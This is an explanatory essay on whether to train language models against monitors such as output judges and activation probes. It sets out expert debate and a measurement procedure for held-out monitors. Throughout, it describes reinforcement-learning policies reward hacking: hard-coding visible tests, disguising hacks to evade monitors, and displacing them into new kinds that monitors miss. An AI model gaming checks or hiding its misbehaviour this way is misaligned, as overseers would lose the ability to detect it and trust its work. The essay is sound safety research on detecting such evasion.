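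Neel Nanda argues the other side in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. Nanda argues that all training optimises an imperfect measure of what the developer wants. Developers accept this for outputs, and Nanda sees no reason in principle to treat activations differently before anyone has done the experiments. Nanda also thinks that training usually finds the solution that is easiest to learn. If breaking the monitor is the only way to do well on a task, the monitor has to be extremely robust. If the policy could also do well by behaving as intended, the monitor only has to be harder to break than good behaviour is to learn, which is a much weaker requirement. Nanda would still rather train against a frozen probe than one that the developer keeps retraining, because a new probe trained afterwards will probably work on the finished model.

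Schoen replied that this misses the point of the rule against training on internals, which is to keep one detector that training hasn't affected. If the developer trains on the activations and the bad behaviour disappears, the obvious explanation is that the activations now hide it. Schoen's larger complaint was about incentives, because AI companies tend to assume that a useful technique causes no obfuscation until somebody proves that it does, when they should have to show that it doesn't. Nanda answered that "held-out detector" covers many tools, which might not all fail together. If linear probes stop working, more flexible probes might still work, and a probe for one concept might work when a probe for another doesn't. Nanda also doubted that developers had much to lose yet, since no existing lie detector seemed trustworthy enough to rely on in an audit.

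Another participant in that discussion guessed that lowering the reward would damage more probes than sending gradients through one probe, because the gradients would break only that probe. Ustaomeroglu and Qu's comparison suggests the opposite.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, takes a position between the two. Replying to the forum essay, he agreed that there is no strong principled reason to train on behaviour but not on reasoning. He thought the priority was to keep some test, and anything remotely similar to it, out of training, and written reasoning seemed to him the best candidate. In an earlier post, he had argued that rewarding only the reasoning process is probably fairly safe but produces less capable models. Rewarding only results leads to a lot of reward hacking, which he thought tolerable because the written reasoning reveals it. He advised against mixing the two kinds of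 reward. Kaufmann and colleagues found that conflicting rewards make reasoning less informative, which supports part of this advice, but they also found mixtures that did no harm.

Another reader of the forum essay objected that held-out data is standard practice throughout machine learning, and that a developer who gives it up should admit to being desperate. The essay's author replied that a held-out test may not be so essential for alignment, since parents don't usually avoid teaching a child how to behave in some situations just to test the child there later. It might be worth accepting a checking monitor that resembles the training monitors if this made training much more effective.

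The critics have the better case on whether to keep some monitors out of training. Without a held-out check, a developer can't tell whether the more effective training worked, whereas the parent can at least keep watching the child in new situations. Schoen is also right about the burden of proof, since the researchers who ran the experiment with judges and probes couldn't guess which monitors would affect which. But these arguments don't support keeping every monitor out of training. In that experiment, including a strong judge in the penalty suppressed most hacking and left the other monitors working better than they did with no penalty, so holding back the best judge can have drawbacks too.

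### What to measure before training

The developer first decides which monitors to train against and which to hold out. The evidence so far favours using the most capable judge of outputs in the training penalty. At least two monitors that read other evidence should be held out, one for checks during training and one that nobody consults until the end. Hidden tests should also be held out wherever the task allows them. The developer then fixes the held-out monitors' prompts, thresholds and reading positions, and writes down which results would stop the run. Without such a rule, it is tempting to explain away a bad result at the end of an expensive run.

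The developer uses labelled responses from the starting policy to record each monitor's average score for hacks, average score for honest responses, and AUC. The developer should store some of these responses for the replay test. The labelled hacks shouldn't come only from prompts that ask a model to cheat. Zhou and Tao cite a 2026 study by Li and colleagues, which found that monitors trained on such examples may miss the hacks that reinforcement learning produces.

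Small trial runs can then measure spillover. The developer trains one group of policies against the planned bundle and another with no monitor, then compares how much worse the held-out monitors become at detecting misbehaviour in each group. Even if hacking escapes the held-out monitors in none of ten trials, the true rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. With 30 trials, the upper limit is about 10%. Results from a small model may also be a poor guide to a larger one.

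### What to measure during training

In the experiment with judges and probes, monitors that degraded usually did so gradually, so a few checks during training have a good chance of catching the decline in time. Each check makes the monitor slightly less independent of the training, especially if the developer adjusts the training in response, which is why it helps to keep a second held-out monitor untouched. It also helps if the people running the training learn only whether a check passed, not which responses failed.

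The program should log raw scores and save intermediate versions of the policy. Zhou and Tao's logs recorded only the penalty after comparison with the rest of the group. Its average stayed between 0.17 and 0.26 in every run and did not show the level of the underlying score. Without saved versions, the researchers couldn't reconstruct how that score had changed. The history matters for probes too, because measuring only the final model would have hidden the order in which Wong and colleagues' policies learned their two kinds of evasion.

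### What to measure afterwards

The developer samples new responses, labels them by running the hidden tests and reading them, and recalculates each monitor's two averages and AUC. Hidden tests also need checking. Zhou and Tao had only two hidden assertions per problem, and thorough enough hard-coding could pass both. In the three runs with less hacking, they examined the passing programs less closely than they had examined the hacks in the run without a monitor. They did read 30 failed programs from each of these runs to check that the policy had not stopped trying, and found that 88 of the 90 were real attempts at a general solution.

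The comparison with the earlier figures shows whether a monitor needs a new threshold or a replacement. In the next table, all scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the new threshold lies halfway between the two averages.

| State of the monitor | Average score, honest work | Average score, hacks | $d'$ | Flagged at the old threshold of 0.5 | Flagged at the new threshold |
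|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 0.70 | 4.0 | 98% of hacks, 2% of honest work | Same |
| Evaded | 0.10 | 0.45 | 3.5 | 31% of hacks, almost no honest work | 96% of hacks, 4% of honest work |
| Degraded | 0.55 | 0.70 | 1.5 | 98% of hacks, 69% of honest work | 77% of hacks, 23% of honest work |

The evaded monitor performs badly at its old threshold but needs only a new one. The degraded monitor has the same fault as the strong judge that began scoring honest work as suspicious, and changing the threshold can't fix it. Recalibration makes sense when the AUC has stayed close to its starting value but recall at the old threshold has dropped. The developer should set the new threshold on one half of the new labelled responses and measure the error rates on the other. The developer can recalibrate a held-out monitor this way after training or at a planned check. If the monitor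 is part of the penalty, a new threshold changes the reward, so the developer has to treat any further training as a new round and repeat the checks.

The scores and labels together suggest which of several explanations is correct. Displacement means that the policy has replaced the misbehaviour the monitors check for with another kind that they don't.

| Training monitors | Held-out monitors | Hidden tests and reading | Likely explanation |
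|---|---|---|---|
| Low scores | Low scores, and they still flag stored hacks | Little misbehaviour, and honest performance has risen | Honesty |
| Low scores | High scores on some responses | The same hacks as before, with a new disguise | Evasion of the training monitors |
| Low scores | Low scores | The same hacks as before, with a new disguise | Evasion that has spilled over to the held-out monitors |
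| Low scores | Low scores, and they still flag stored hacks | A new kind of hack, or a loss of quality that no monitor measures | Displacement |
| Low scores | High scores on most responses | Little misbehaviour | Held-out monitors have degraded and raise false alarms |

When every monitor gives a low score, the only way to tell evasion, where the model disguises its old hack, from displacement, where it switches to a different one, is to read the responses. In one of Zhou and Tao's runs, 113 of the 128 final responses passed the visible test and failed a hidden one, but 86 of those 113 didn't simply hard-code the visible test's answer. The researchers haven't established what those 86 programs did instead, so they could be either evasion or displacement. A new monitor would have to look for different things in each case.

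If the checks reveal evasion, it is safer to go back to a version saved before the evasion began and change the task or the training monitors than to add the held-out monitor to the penalty and continue training. Adding the monitor is quicker, but it can then no longer serve as a held-out check, and further training can improve the ways the policy has already learned to hide misbehaviour. It is also safer to count the new run as another attempt when judging whether it passes.
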